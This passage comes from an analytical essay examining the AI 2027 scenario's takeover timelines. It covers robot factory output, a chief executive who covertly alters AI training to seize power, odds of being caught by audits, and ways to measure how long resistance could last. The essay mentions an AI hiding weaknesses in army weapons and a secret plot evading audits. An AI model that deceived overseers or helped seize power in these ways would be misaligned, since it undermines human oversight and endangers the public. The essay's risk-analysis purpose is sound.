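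The killing in mid-2030 depends more on robots, because by then the AI has to be able to manage without people. *AI 2027* assumes that AI would convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. For factories run by people, Denain and Rivière's plausible range works out to roughly 400,000 to 800,000 humanoids a month at the end of 2030, which is still below the scenario's level two years earlier. The comparison is inexact because many of the machines in *AI 2027* are not humanoids.

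With production that slow, people who realised the danger in 2028 or 2029 could still shut down power stations and factories that the AI needed. Resistance could physically succeed for at least two more years. But the extra time would help only if enough of them wanted to resist, and in the scenario almost nobody does.

If the committee in the slowdown ending wanted to end democracy by force, it would depend on robots sooner. Factory conversion starts in February 2028, and planners expect to produce a million robots a month by the middle of the year. If the conversion took five times as long, production would not reach that rate until late 2029 or early 2030. Until then, the committee would probably need human soldiers, who could refuse.

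### Testing the chief executive's 17 months

The length of the chief executive's takeover depends heavily on the US electoral calendar. He has the training altered 15 months before a presidential election and uses AI to help his side during the campaign. The table shows how the interval changes under different assumptions if he still has to wait for an ally to become president.

| Assumption | When his ally takes office | Interval |
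|---|---|---|
| As in the story | January 2029 | 17 months |
| Capable robots arrive two years later | January 2029 | 17 months |
| He alters the training two years later | January 2033 | 41 months |
| Government and media adopt the AI too slowly for it to influence the 2028 election | January 2033 | 65 months |

A delay of a few months in adoption could therefore set him back four years. He might avoid the wait by winning over the sitting president, or by exploiting weaknesses his AI had hidden in the army's weapons. Slower adoption of robots would limit the second option, because the army would have fewer autonomous weapons to take over.

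The delay would also expose him to more audits. If the chance of discovery were 2 percent a month, as in the earlier example of a secret plot, he would have a 29 percent chance of being caught within 17 months and a 73 percent chance within 65.

### When timelines change the interval

People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive may still agree about how long resistance would last. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If every event in the scenario happened a year later, the intervals between events would stay the same, except any that depend on an election.

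Estimates of this interval depend on how fast AI is expected to improve. During 2027, the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Five years would give officials time to notice that they were losing control and courts time to rule.

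The AI Futures Project now wants governments to slow AI development. Its Plan A calls for a deal between the United States and China, with much more openness about AI development. Thomas Larsen, who works on the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the AI transition should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than one year. Suppose a new ruler needed two years to consolidate power. A one-year transition could happen entirely while the ruler was still vulnerable. If the transition took ten years at a steady pace, only about a fifth of it would happen in that time, and the ruler would have to consolidate power with much weaker AI.

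### What would make an estimate credible

A credible estimate would have to define the starting event and the end point in advance, so that two observers would assign them the same dates. It would also have to specify the kind of ruler.

Measuring AI's effect by observing real seizures of power would take too long. About 27 percent of the recent dictators on Svolik's list lasted less than a year. If AI halved that share, a standard statistical formula implies that researchers would need about 135 new dictators with AI, and a similar number without it, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Between 1990 and 2014, about six dictators took office each year, so even if every new one used AI, collecting 135 cases would take more than twenty years.

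Researchers could get useful evidence sooner by timing the separate tasks involved in securing power. They could measure how long a ministry needs before it can pay pensions on time with half its staff, or how long a police force takes to connect AI to its existing cameras. Comparing countries, as Xu compared Chinese counties, could test whether rulers with newer surveillance systems face fewer coup attempts, though rulers who fear a coup may be the first to buy them.

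Tabletop exercises could test how the tasks affect one another. The AI Futures Project ran some while writing *AI 2027*. A more demanding version would have former officials and officers play the ruler's subordinates, give both sides current AI systems, and repeat the exercise with different delays for robots, courts and office work. Because the players would not be risking prison or their lives, the exercises would be more useful for finding which task delays the rest than for estimating how many people would defect.

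Forecasters could also make predictions on questions that later events will resolve. Denain and Rivière published a set of such questions about robot production with the forecasting site Metaculus. Similar questions could cover the first army to let one supplier's AI control most of its drones, or the first tax office to run for a month without human caseworkers. The answers would replace some of the guesses behind the scenarios with observations, though they would not show when a consolidation period would end.
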